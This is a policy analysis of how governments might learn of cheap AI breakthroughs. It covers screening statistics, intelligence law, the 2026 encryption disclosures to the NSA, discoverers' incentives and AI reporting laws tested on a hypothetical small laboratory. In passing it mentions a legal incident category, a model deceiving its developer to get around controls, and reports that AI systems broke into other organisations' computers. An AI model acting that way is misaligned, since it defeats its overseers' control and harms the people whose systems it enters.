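Breakthroughs are rare, so even a good system for detecting them would mostly flag groups that had not made one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that exactly one of the 2,000 research groups imagined earlier has found a compute-cheap method. An agency combines everything it collects into a single screen. The screen catches a real breakthrough 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the other groups. The chance that a flagged group has the method is

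P(breakthrough, given an alert) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 1,999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.9 / 100.85 ≈ 0.9%.

The agency would have about 100 false alerts and, at best, one true one. Making the screen catch every breakthrough would raise the chance that an alert is real to only 1.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise that chance to about 8%, so the agency should put its effort into ruling out groups that haven't made a breakthrough.

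One way to do that is to apply a second screen to the groups that the first one flagged. If the second screen were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about five false alerts would remain, and a group flagged by both would have a 14% chance of having the breakthrough. But the agency would miss a real breakthrough 19% of the time instead of 10%. The two screens would also probably not be independent, because a talented team that has just raised money and stopped talking to friends will look suspicious on both, whether it has a breakthrough or an ordinary product.

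These figures also show why Scher's assumption of a ban matters so much. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. If the number of groups fell in the same proportion, the agency would have 20 to 200 to watch. With the original screen, a flagged group would then have an 8% to 49% chance of being the right one. Without a ban, the agency would have to find the one group that matters among 1,999 others working legally.

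A small office could check a hundred alerts if it only had to visit each group and ask questions. If checking required recruiting an agent or tapping telephones, the agency would have to spy on about 100 groups that had made no breakthrough.

### What agencies may not do at home

An American intelligence agency can target a foreign laboratory simply because its work matters to the United States, though DeepSeek still surprised Washington. The agency's officers may break the other country's law, and risk arrest if caught there, but they don't have to show an American court that the foreign researchers have done anything wrong.

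American law is much stricter about collecting intelligence inside the country. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers and any role in internal security. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needs an order from a special court to tap somebody's communications in the United States for intelligence purposes. To get one, it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, whereas an ordinary criminal wiretap requires probable cause of a crime.

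Four Americans who find a better way to train AI are not agents of a foreign power and have committed no crime, so officials can only read what they publish, listen to anyone who volunteers information, and ask questions that the team may decline to answer. Intelligence agencies also find it hard to talk to American companies at all, as The Cipher Brief's account of the DeepSeek episode describes. The United States might therefore have a source inside a start-up in Hangzhou but know nothing about one in California.

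There are good reasons for these limits. In the illustration above, a government that wiretapped every flagged group at home would be listening almost entirely to innocent people and learning their commercial secrets. Some of them would move abroad or stop talking to officials, making it harder for the government to hear of a breakthrough from the discoverer, the best source it could have.

A government may also learn of a breakthrough at a domestic laboratory by spying on a rival state that found out first. If the National Security Agency intercepts a rival service's messages about its source in a Californian company, it may learn that the company is worth investigating. The rules restrict what agencies can keep and share about Americans mentioned in such messages, but they make exceptions when a name is needed to understand the intelligence.

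Other governments face fewer limits on gathering intelligence from laboratories in their own countries. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. A Chinese start-up would therefore have little basis for refusing to answer officials' questions, but the officials would first have to know which start-up to ask.

American officials describe their domestic task mainly as protection. After the OpenAI arrest, FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American innovation in this field "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities", according to the US Department of Justice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the intelligence community was committed to protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats. Both were talking about OpenAI, an obvious target for spies. Counterintelligence can protect a start-up only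 after someone realises it has something to protect, and neither official mentioned looking for such start-ups in his statement.

### How AI may change espionage

Mulligan expects AI to make surveillance much cheaper. Security services already have cameras outside the homes and workplaces of suspected intelligence officers, but until recently they lacked the staff to go through the footage. Software can now recognise faces and pick out unusual patterns of movement. A researcher filmed meeting an intelligence officer may go to prison, so officers will find it harder to meet sources in heavily watched countries. Mulligan thinks agencies will rely more on officers whom nobody suspects of having government connections.

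Anyone can now get satellite pictures and the software to analyse them, and Mulligan expects AI to make other kinds of technical collection as widely available. If so, a middle-sized country could watch foreign laboratories in a way that only a few powers can today, and more governments might learn of a breakthrough before it became public. Mulligan himself thinks human sources will become more valuable because everybody will have good technical collection.

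He also expects many convincing fakes. In his example, a country uses AI to generate ten false telephone calls for every sensitive call it makes. An eavesdropper can't tell them apart, but a human source may know which are real. A laboratory could similarly fill its internal messages with invented experiments. Dishonest sources can also use a language model to keep producing plausible reports of a breakthrough that never happened. An agency that insists on seeing code will be harder to fool, though a specialist will still have to spend time checking each false claim.

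The OpenAI case shows some of this on a small scale. Prosecutors say Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts of some of his recordings and had renamed files according to their content. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the *Financial Times*, puts the total at more than 160 hours. One person would need four working weeks to listen to that much audio, but could search a transcript in seconds. According to the same report, prosecutors say he also repeatedly asked Codex, one of OpenAI's AI tools, for details of the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi AI company. An assistant that can search a company's internal messages would be just as helpful to someone looking for a new training method. OpenAI says it used its models to study the recorder and identify the employee who had planted it.

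If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know what a laboratory has found. Scher points out that such systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, and that once they are good enough, a secret project will need only compute. Mulligan accepts that intelligence from human sources becomes less valuable overall as fewer people have access to secrets. If two people and a few hundred AI agents made a breakthrough on rented chips, a foreign agency would have only two people it could try to recruit. If both refused, the agency would have to break into their computers. Their own government would need a court's permission to do that.

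## The encryption weaknesses disclosed to the NSA in 2026, and why a discoverer would report or conceal

American agencies may not tap a domestic lab's phones without good cause, so at home they depend largely on discoverers choosing to report what they find. By the start of December 2026, several AI companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in widely used encryption. As far as anyone has said, the government learned of the weaknesses from the companies themselves, without needing a spy, a leak or a published paper.

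The companies reported mathematical findings that their AI systems had apparently helped produce, not a new way of building AI. The case is still the best recent example of a private discoverer telling a government about something it could have kept secret.

### What officials have confirmed

On 2 December 2026, the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, The Record, 2026). The agency urged those who run or supply the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Quantum computers are still in development but could do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers.

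On the same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president. The three agencies judged that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true. Spies store encrypted messages they cannot read yet in the hope of reading them later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit this year still matters to an agency whose information must stay secret for decades.

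The NSA's technical guidance listed several cryptographic methods for operators to find and remove, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The list is a poor clue to what the companies had found, although readers took it as one. The agency did not claim that anyone had broken those methods, and it does not approve any of them for national security systems anyway. It accepted one older method, RSA with a long, 3,072-bit key, as a stopgap. The agency wanted operators to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

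The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and thought it would remain a matter for states. The NCSC had heard of it from the Americans through classified channels, and he told journalists that questions about who had made it were "for NSA".

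Both governments had therefore recognised the discovery by then. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that someone competent had also confirmed it by checking the mathematics.

### Anthropic's published papers

Two days before the warning, on 30 November, Anthropic had published four papers on a different subject, which many people confused with the warning. The papers concern lattice cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of finding short distances in a grid of points with hundreds of dimensions. The main post-quantum standards use it. Anthropic described how a powerful quantum computer might attack the mathematics behind those standards, though no such computer exists. The company wrote that the results had no practical consequences for present systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

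Whitehouse said that the discovery behind the warning was "not in the same ballpark" as this work. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that an American official also called it a different discovery. The NSA's advice suggests the same, since the agency would probably not have urged everyone to adopt the lattice standards quickly, and left them unchanged, if the papers had alarmed it.

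The papers are a second, better documented example of voluntary reporting. Before publishing, Anthropic showed its results to the US government and to outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group. It is not known how long before publication officials saw them.

### What unnamed sources add

The *Financial Times* named OpenAI and Anthropic as the source of the undisclosed findings. newmoney's Greek account of that report, *OpenAI και Anthropic*, describes the two companies and the government working closely on how to handle the findings. Two people who had been briefed said the findings did not break RSA-2048, the standard version of RSA that protects much of the web, online banking and email.

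The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, some weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays this on a small technology site. By 4 December neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. It reportedly came before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA. If the people who spoke to the *Financial Times* are right, the rumours were correct that there was a secret but wrong about what it was, as the suspicions about DES had been.

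In mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told his researchers to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems that might break encryption. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to an internal message seen by The Information. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* adds that the company restricted this research without halting it completely, and that only staff who needed to know could now see it. No source connects the restriction to the NSA, though the timing would fit a request from the agency.

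### What is still unknown

Nobody has published the date of the discovery, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the government took to learn of it. The NSA presumably took the matter seriously by November, when it asked for a pause. The companies might have told the agency within days of the discovery or after months of argument. It is also unclear whether they had reported anything before the NSA asked for the pause, and whether they complied.

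It is also unclear how many discoveries there were. Whitehouse spoke of one, while the NSA wrote of several and of more than one company. If OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weakness separately, a third group with a similar model could find it too. Two security firms had just separately found the same flaws in ordinary software. In October 2026 the PHP project, whose programming language runs an estimated 70% of the web, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Calif had found them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz had found them as well.

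The NSA may already have known of the weakness. According to Faisal, the *New York Times* reported that the agency had spent recent months using AI to test cryptographic standards and had guarded the results closely. If it did know, it would have had good reason to keep quiet, as GCHQ did when Diffie and Hellman published.

Other governments learned much less. The European Commission's spokesperson said the Commission shared the NSA's concerns, according to the Miami television station WSVN, but did not claim that anyone had told it the details. China and Russia learned on 2 December, when the public did, that encryption in current use had a weakness that a good AI system could probably find. Even that helps a rival, which can put its own mathematicians and models to work on the problem knowing there is something to find.

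### What a discoverer gains by telling

A company that finds a weakness in encryption cannot fix the world's computers alone. The government could instruct the operators of military networks. Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Oracle were also briefed, and late on 2 December those six joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a statement supporting the official guidance. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the internet's traffic, moved its deadline for post-quantum encryption from 2029 to 2027. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, attributed the change to "new information".

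Reporting also gives a company some protection from blame, because it can show that it gave a warning if thieves later exploit the weakness. It may also improve the company's reputation. Philip Reiner, who runs the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that the laboratories had "disclosed responsibly". A government that knows about a discovery can also help to protect it. CBS News pointed out that thieves might take any code-breaking method that a laboratory discovered, and Reiner wanted AI companies to guard their models like national security assets.

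Reporting also gives the discoverer influence. OpenAI and Anthropic helped decide how the government would respond, while other large companies had to ask officials what the threat was. The developer of a new AI method might similarly hope to shape the rules for it, since the first company to explain a subject to officials has an advantage over later ones.

### What telling can cost

After a report, the discoverer no longer controls who knows. By 3 December at least twelve organisations knew something of the encryption findings: the two AI companies, three American agencies, the NCSC and the six other technology companies. Suppose that each had a 2% chance of leaking the secret within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak would be

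1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%.

A leaked encryption weakness does less harm as people replace the weak systems, but a leaked learning method can't be made secret again, and its discoverer loses any advantage it had over those who now have a copy.

Officials may also restrict a discoverer's research. If the NSA made its request because of what the companies had told it, the companies lost some freedom to pursue their research within weeks of reporting. A large company can pause one line of research among hundreds, but a team of four with a single method would have nothing else to work on.

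Developers can also be harmed when their research is not secret. In June 2026 an American export control forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Governments use such controls to keep technology from foreign states that might turn it against them, and officials who believe that a model would help an adversary do so have a serious reason to act, even if it harms the developer. But the founder of a start-up would still notice that a company known to have powerful systems had been forced to withdraw them.

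The founder could draw too strong a lesson from this. Anthropic could hardly have hidden models that it was offering to customers, and it continued to deal with the government after the control. It showed officials its lattice results before publishing them that November, and was reportedly working closely with them on the undisclosed findings. The episode gives a small team a stronger reason to conceal a breakthrough, because a small team can stay unknown and may not need customers.

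A discoverer can lose time by reporting, even to friendly officials. They need time to understand the claim, find somebody to test it and consult one another, and they may ask the discoverer to wait in the meantime. If the method gives its owner only a year's lead over competitors, a three-month wait takes away a quarter of it.

### A rough test of whether to report

A discoverer who thinks only of money should report when

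G > r × V.

V is what the discoverer expects to earn from exclusive, unrestricted use of the method, r is the added risk that reporting will lead to the loss of V through a leak or a restriction, and G is the total benefit of reporting.

For a company that finds a broken cipher, V is close to zero because the company isn't allowed to read other people's messages and can't openly sell the means of doing so. Its own business relies on encryption, so it gains from a repair, and even a small G is enough to make it report the weakness.

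The incentives are different for a new AI method. Suppose its discoverer expects to earn $1 billion from exclusive use and thinks that reporting adds a 5% risk of losing it all. Reporting would then have an expected cost of $50 million. A $1 million government reward would change the decision only if the discoverer put the added risk below 0.1%. Persuading the discoverer that the risk was 2% instead of 5% would reduce the expected cost by $30 million and might cost the government very little.

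A discoverer who is unsure whether to report will tend to wait, especially while the results still look modest, because they can always report later but can't take a report back. The main pressure against waiting is the fear that somebody else will find the method first.

Some people report a discovery for reasons other than money. Frisch and Peierls told the British government about the bomb without being paid, and they had good reason to fear what Germany would do with the same idea. An AI researcher may have a similar fear about a method that any state could copy. The calculation shows how much a government is asking of people who don't feel that way.

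### Six kinds of discoverer

Large American companies have the easiest access to officials. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' copy of *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, had led technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council. Such a company knows which officials to contact and would not want to risk its government business by hiding a discovery.

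A large company also tends to advertise what its models can do. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI turned its best model on the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. In October 2026, OpenAI put more than 700 papers online. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that it did not name the model or release the prompts that had produced the results, although a group of mathematicians had recommended doing so. The papers showed that OpenAI had a very capable system, but not how it had built it. A large company will probably also tell officials much more about what its models can do than about its methods.

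The table gives a rough judgement of how each kind of discoverer would behave if nothing obliged it to report.

| Discoverer | Reason to tell | Reason to keep quiet | When the home state would probably hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Contracts, influence, already under scrutiny | Restrictions on its products | Before release, with few details of the method |
| Start-up | Protection from theft | The method may be all that it owns | Late, unless an investor or employee talks |
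| University group | Credit for being first | Fear that a better-equipped rival will overtake it | On publication |
| Open-source developer | Others will improve the work | Doubts about whether release is safe | On release, like everyone else |
| Lone researcher | Worry about being solely responsible | No contacts, and little hope of being believed | Unpredictable |
| State laboratory | Duty, and the hope of a larger budget | Secrecy between agencies | Quickly, but perhaps only one ministry |

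The start-up is the most worrying case because its interests and the government's differ most. It may have to describe the method to a few wealthy investors to raise money, so they could know of the breakthrough before any official does. But if the method runs on ten chips, the start-up might not need investors.

University groups and open-source developers would hide little, but because they publish their work, their own government would learn of a breakthrough no sooner than its rivals. University researchers may also be becoming more cautious about sharing. After OpenAI's release, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, suggested that some of his colleagues might now talk less openly about unfinished work because they feared their ideas had contributed to the results through their use of AI tools.

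A lone researcher has the most trouble getting officials to listen. They hear from many people who wrongly believe they have made a great discovery, and even a researcher with working code needs to find someone willing to run it. A state laboratory can easily reach its own government, but it may tell only the agency that funds it.

Some discoverers would keep quiet for safety reasons. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in California that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced that most of its research would be undisclosed by default. Its staff could still decide to release a particular result, usually because they expected this to make AI safer. MIRI feared that a better understanding of AI might also help others build more powerful systems sooner. It also wanted its researchers to be able to follow an idea without worrying about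 whether it would be safe to publish.

After that, an observer could learn no more from MIRI's silence than from an AI company's. Two years later its leaders announced that the main research effort behind the policy had largely failed, so the secrecy had not been a sign of progress.

A group that decides not to publish a discovery must still decide whether to tell a government. Szilard wanted physicists to keep fission results out of the journals, but he also went to great trouble to get a warning to Roosevelt. A team with MIRI's worries might do the same if it believed that only a state could keep a dangerous method from spreading. It might instead tell no one, for fear that a government would rush to use the method. Officials could improve their chances of being told by getting to know such groups beforehand, since people are more likely to confide in someone they have met.

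### Why encryption is an easy case

An encryption weakness has obvious victims, including the company that finds it. The NSA is the obvious place to report one, because protecting the government's codes is one of its main jobs. The agency employs many mathematicians who can check such a claim, and it could recommend an existing remedy. Whitehouse put the share of British internet traffic with post-quantum protection at about 70%.

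None of this holds for a new way of training AI. It harms nobody at first, and it earns money as long as its owner can use it. The people it may eventually harm, such as workers who lose their jobs or the targets of a better weapon, don't know they are at risk. Officials have no replacement to recommend. The discoverer might reasonably call the Pentagon, the NSA, the Department of Energy or a government testing body, and each might think another was responsible.

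A claimed AI breakthrough is also harder to judge than an attack on a cipher, which a mathematician can check line by line. A learning method that does well on toy problems may or may not lead to something important, and its discoverer may honestly think there is nothing to report yet. Chen could tell his staff which mathematical problems to avoid because everybody knows what a broken cipher would mean, but he could not have given them a similar list of learning algorithms.

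OpenAI briefed officials early on its first reasoning model, which is evidence that a discoverer might report even a new AI method worth a great deal of money. But OpenAI was a large company about to launch a product, and nothing public indicates that it told them how the training worked. The briefings suggest that big companies will announce a new ability early, but they leave open whether anyone would hand over a method.

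Voluntary reporting also looks more dependable than it is because only the reports become known. The public would see what it sees now whether two groups found the encryption weakness and both told the government, or ten found it and eight kept quiet. Researchers outside the big companies can run freely available models on their own computers, and nobody can make them report such a weakness privately instead of posting it online or saving it for their own use.

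### A contact point, a safe harbour and rewards

A named contact point for discoverers would be the cheapest improvement. The United States has had something similar since September 2023, when the NSA announced an AI security centre inside the unit that works with private industry (Associated Press, *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center*, 2023). But the centre's task was to protect AI systems that matter to national security, so somebody with a new learning algorithm would have no particular reason to think of contacting it.

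The NSA may also be the wrong recipient, because it breaks encryption as well as protecting it. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reported suspicions that an encryption standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works with the NSA on such standards, had a back door. NIST insisted that it would not weaken a standard for any agency. A discoverer who remembers that dispute, or the NSA's treatment of cryptographers in the 1970s, may prefer to report to a civilian office.

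A nervous start-up could consult independent experts before going to the government. Anthropic took its lattice results to outside cryptographers as well as to the government, and a panel of AI researchers could similarly tell a start-up whether its result deserved official attention. The panel would need members who did not work for the start-up's competitors, and they would be hard to find because a few companies employ so many of the specialists.

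Officials could also test a claim without learning how the method works. The team could bring its code to a government site, train a model there on eight H100s with data that officials had checked, and then delete the code. The officials would then give the model unpublished problems to find out what the method could do with so little hardware. If training took the 2 × 10²² operations that Byrnes suggests, eight H100s at full speed would need about 29 days. At $2 an hour per chip, the computing would cost roughly $11,000, so the main burdens would be the month's delay and the specialists' time. The team would still have to trust the officials not to copy the code while it ran.

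A safe harbour is a legal promise that people who report will not suffer for it. American companies that share information about cyberattacks already have some of this protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. In October 2025 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, urged Congress to renew the act for the long term, according to FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025). A version for AI discoveries could bar officials from passing the method to competitors, exempt it from public records requests, and stop prosecutors from using the report as evidence of a minor rule violation.

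However, no government could credibly promise to leave the discovery alone. It wants to know about a breakthrough so that it can act, and if the method turned out to be dangerous, it would break the promise or regret keeping it. It could more credibly promise a fair procedure, with a hearing before any restriction, a time limit and compensation for losses. American law already lets inventors seek compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order. Discoverers would still have to believe that officials would honour the arrangement in an emergency, which the events of June 2026 probably made harder.

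Rewards would work best for people with little to lose by disclosing. A lone researcher might exchange a method for $1 million and official recognition, while a start-up that expected to earn $1 billion from it would not. A prize would also attract many mistaken claims, though requiring claimants to submit working code would remove most of them.

A government might do better to offer time on its chips than a prize. A small team with a promising method usually wants to know how it behaves at a larger scale. The team could test this on a government machine, and doing so would bring it into contact with people who could understand the result. If the gain grows with scale, as the Transformer's did, the offer would be worth far more than a modest prize. But this could speed up the development the government wanted to be warned about, so the government would have to be ready to watch the larger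 run closely and stop it.

Cairncross thinks visible results matter more than any of these protections. He said companies will share more if they see the government act on what they report. The encryption warning was an unusually public example, and operators were given new instructions the day it appeared. After a report of a new AI method, officials might well do their most important work in secret, so the next discoverer would have no way of knowing that the last one had been right to report.

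## Reporting laws tested on a ten-person laboratory

If discoverers won't volunteer what they have found, a government can legally require them to report it. By the end of 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws requiring some AI developers to give officials certain information. A hypothetical case shows what officials would learn under these laws about a breakthrough that needs little compute.

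Suppose a laboratory with ten staff and no revenue has trained a system from scratch with 10²² FLOP, and the system outperforms the best commercial models at most tasks. Only the staff have access to it, and they use it only for their own research. Eight chips would have done the training in about six weeks for roughly $17,000, if they ran at the same rate as DeepSeek's and cost the same $2 an hour. Must any of the staff tell a government, and if so, what must they report and by when?

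### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning people or companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The ten-person laboratory used a ten-thousandth of that, so SB 53 does not require it to report anything.

A developer above the threshold must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe,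 unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. A developer that made a breakthrough without any such harm or deception would have no incident to report.

SB 53 has stricter rules for "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, normally every three months. This comes closest to what a government would need, because it covers models the public has never seen. But the summary is about risk, so a company could write an honest one without mentioning how it trained the model.

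New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. Accredited universities in the state are exempt for academic research, so if the ten people were a university group, they could go well past 10²⁶ FLOP without having to report.

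The governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The act again uses the two thresholds and has a 72-hour deadline, but reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. From 2028 large developers must also pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they have followed the rules on safety plans and disclosures. Those rules don't require them to reveal new training methods.

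These three acts would not cover the ten people even after a disaster. If their system escaped and did a billion dollars' worth of damage, it still wouldn't count as a frontier model, and California and Illinois only encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models. Other laws might well apply by then, but officials would almost certainly already know that something had happened.

The acts have a less obvious gap at the large companies. The acts' duties concern frontier models, so if a company with billions in revenue found the same method and trained the same 10²² FLOP system, the system would be too small to count and the company would not have to mention it in its quarterly summaries. The company would come under the acts again only if it used the method in a much larger model.

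The answer is less clear if the laboratory starts from somebody else's model. All three acts count the compute of the original training run and of any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the ten people had downloaded a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP and improved it with 10²² more, a court might decide that they had trained a frontier model, or that they had only modified one. An earlier draft of the Illinois act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), would have made outsiders who modify a frontier model frontier developers if they met the definition themselves. The final act doesn't contain that clause.

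### The European Union's capability test

The *EU AI Act* would come much closer to catching the laboratory, because it considers a model's capabilities as well as its training compute. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but a model trained with less compute can have them too, as the laboratory's system plainly does.

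Article 52 requires the provider of such a model to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The laboratory escapes this duty for a different reason. It hasn't placed its model on the market, and the act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, or puts a system into service under its own name (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the act also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. One could argue that the ten people have put their system into service by using it every day. But the act's preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes, if no product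 or service for others depends on them and they don't affect people's rights.

The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools, rather than its compute, can be decisive. This makes the power a sensible one for dealing with a small, very capable model. However, the model still has to be on the market, and somebody has to have told the Commission or the panel about it. A panel member who had read the laboratory's papers might raise the alarm, but this laboratory has published nothing.

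If the ten people started selling access in Europe, their low compute would not exempt them for long. The European Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, but its *General FAQ* states that a model below this can still qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The laboratory would then have to notify the Commission, and the notification would probably arrive at about the time the first customers were telling other people about the system. A laboratory that sold its system only in America would not have to notify the Commission.

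Providers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents to the Commission (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). The table lists this duty with the others and, in its last row, a Chinese rule on software flaws for contrast.

| Law | Who must report | What | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority |
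| | The same, with revenue above $500 million | Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Same compute threshold | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority |
| | Same revenue threshold | Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | Same office |
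| Illinois SB 315 | Same compute threshold | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; in imminent danger, a suitable authority |
| | Same revenue threshold | Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | Emergency management agency |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a model with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | That the model meets the condition | Two weeks | European Commission |
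| | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Serious incident | Without undue delay | European Commission |
| China's 2021 rule | Provider of a network product | Software vulnerability | 48 hours | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

The ten people have no duty under any of the four AI laws.

### The American federal government

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that Illinois later copied, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which was still ten times the compute the laboratory used.

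The main federal arrangement since then is voluntary. In late September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord, a commitment to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. The laboratory has not signed it and, with ten staff, would have difficulty forming the committee.

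On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (Super intelligence is the administration's new name for AI in general.) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first official meeting, on 15 October. The members adopted a charter that gives them until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. They also commissioned a report on AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of the vice-chairs, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

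Two days later Clayton told a television interviewer that the government wanted to be seen as "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the task force was chartered to find ways to respond better under existing legal powers, so a new duty for small developers looked unlikely that autumn. The discussion was also mostly about incidents, because AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers that summer (the next section covers how long governments waited to be told). Clayton did say he wanted a candid exchange in which the government is informed of "each step", which could include discoveries if a company chose to mention them.

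### Why the duties follow size or harm

Some of the explanation is in the California act's opening findings, which state that legislation should track the most advanced AI "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Lawmakers also acknowledged there that models from smaller developers may pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation. The findings present incident reports as a way for the government to respond if advanced capabilities emerge, but the duty to report begins only with an incident, such as a death or a model deceiving its makers, which can happen long after the capability emerges.

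Size and harm also leave records. A prosecutor can obtain the bill for a training run, a company's accounts or a coroner's report. Proving that ten people knew in March that their method was important is much harder, particularly if they thought it was a curiosity. To punish people for not reporting a discovery, a legislature would have to define what counts as one, and researchers often recognise a discovery only years later.

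China has nevertheless imposed a reporting duty that begins when a company learns of a problem. Since September 2021, companies that provide network products there have had to tell the industry ministry about any flaw in a product that an attacker could use, within 48 hours of learning of it. The duty applies to companies of any size, even if nobody has exploited the flaw. Officials can therefore learn of a flaw before the company has fixed it, and Western critics suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies use the reports to attack foreign computers in the meantime.

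The rule has not always worked quickly. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that many companies use, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry learned of the flaw about two weeks later, from someone else, and suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. Log4j wasn't Alibaba's product, so the company may not have technically broken the rule, but the suspension showed other companies what the ministry expected.

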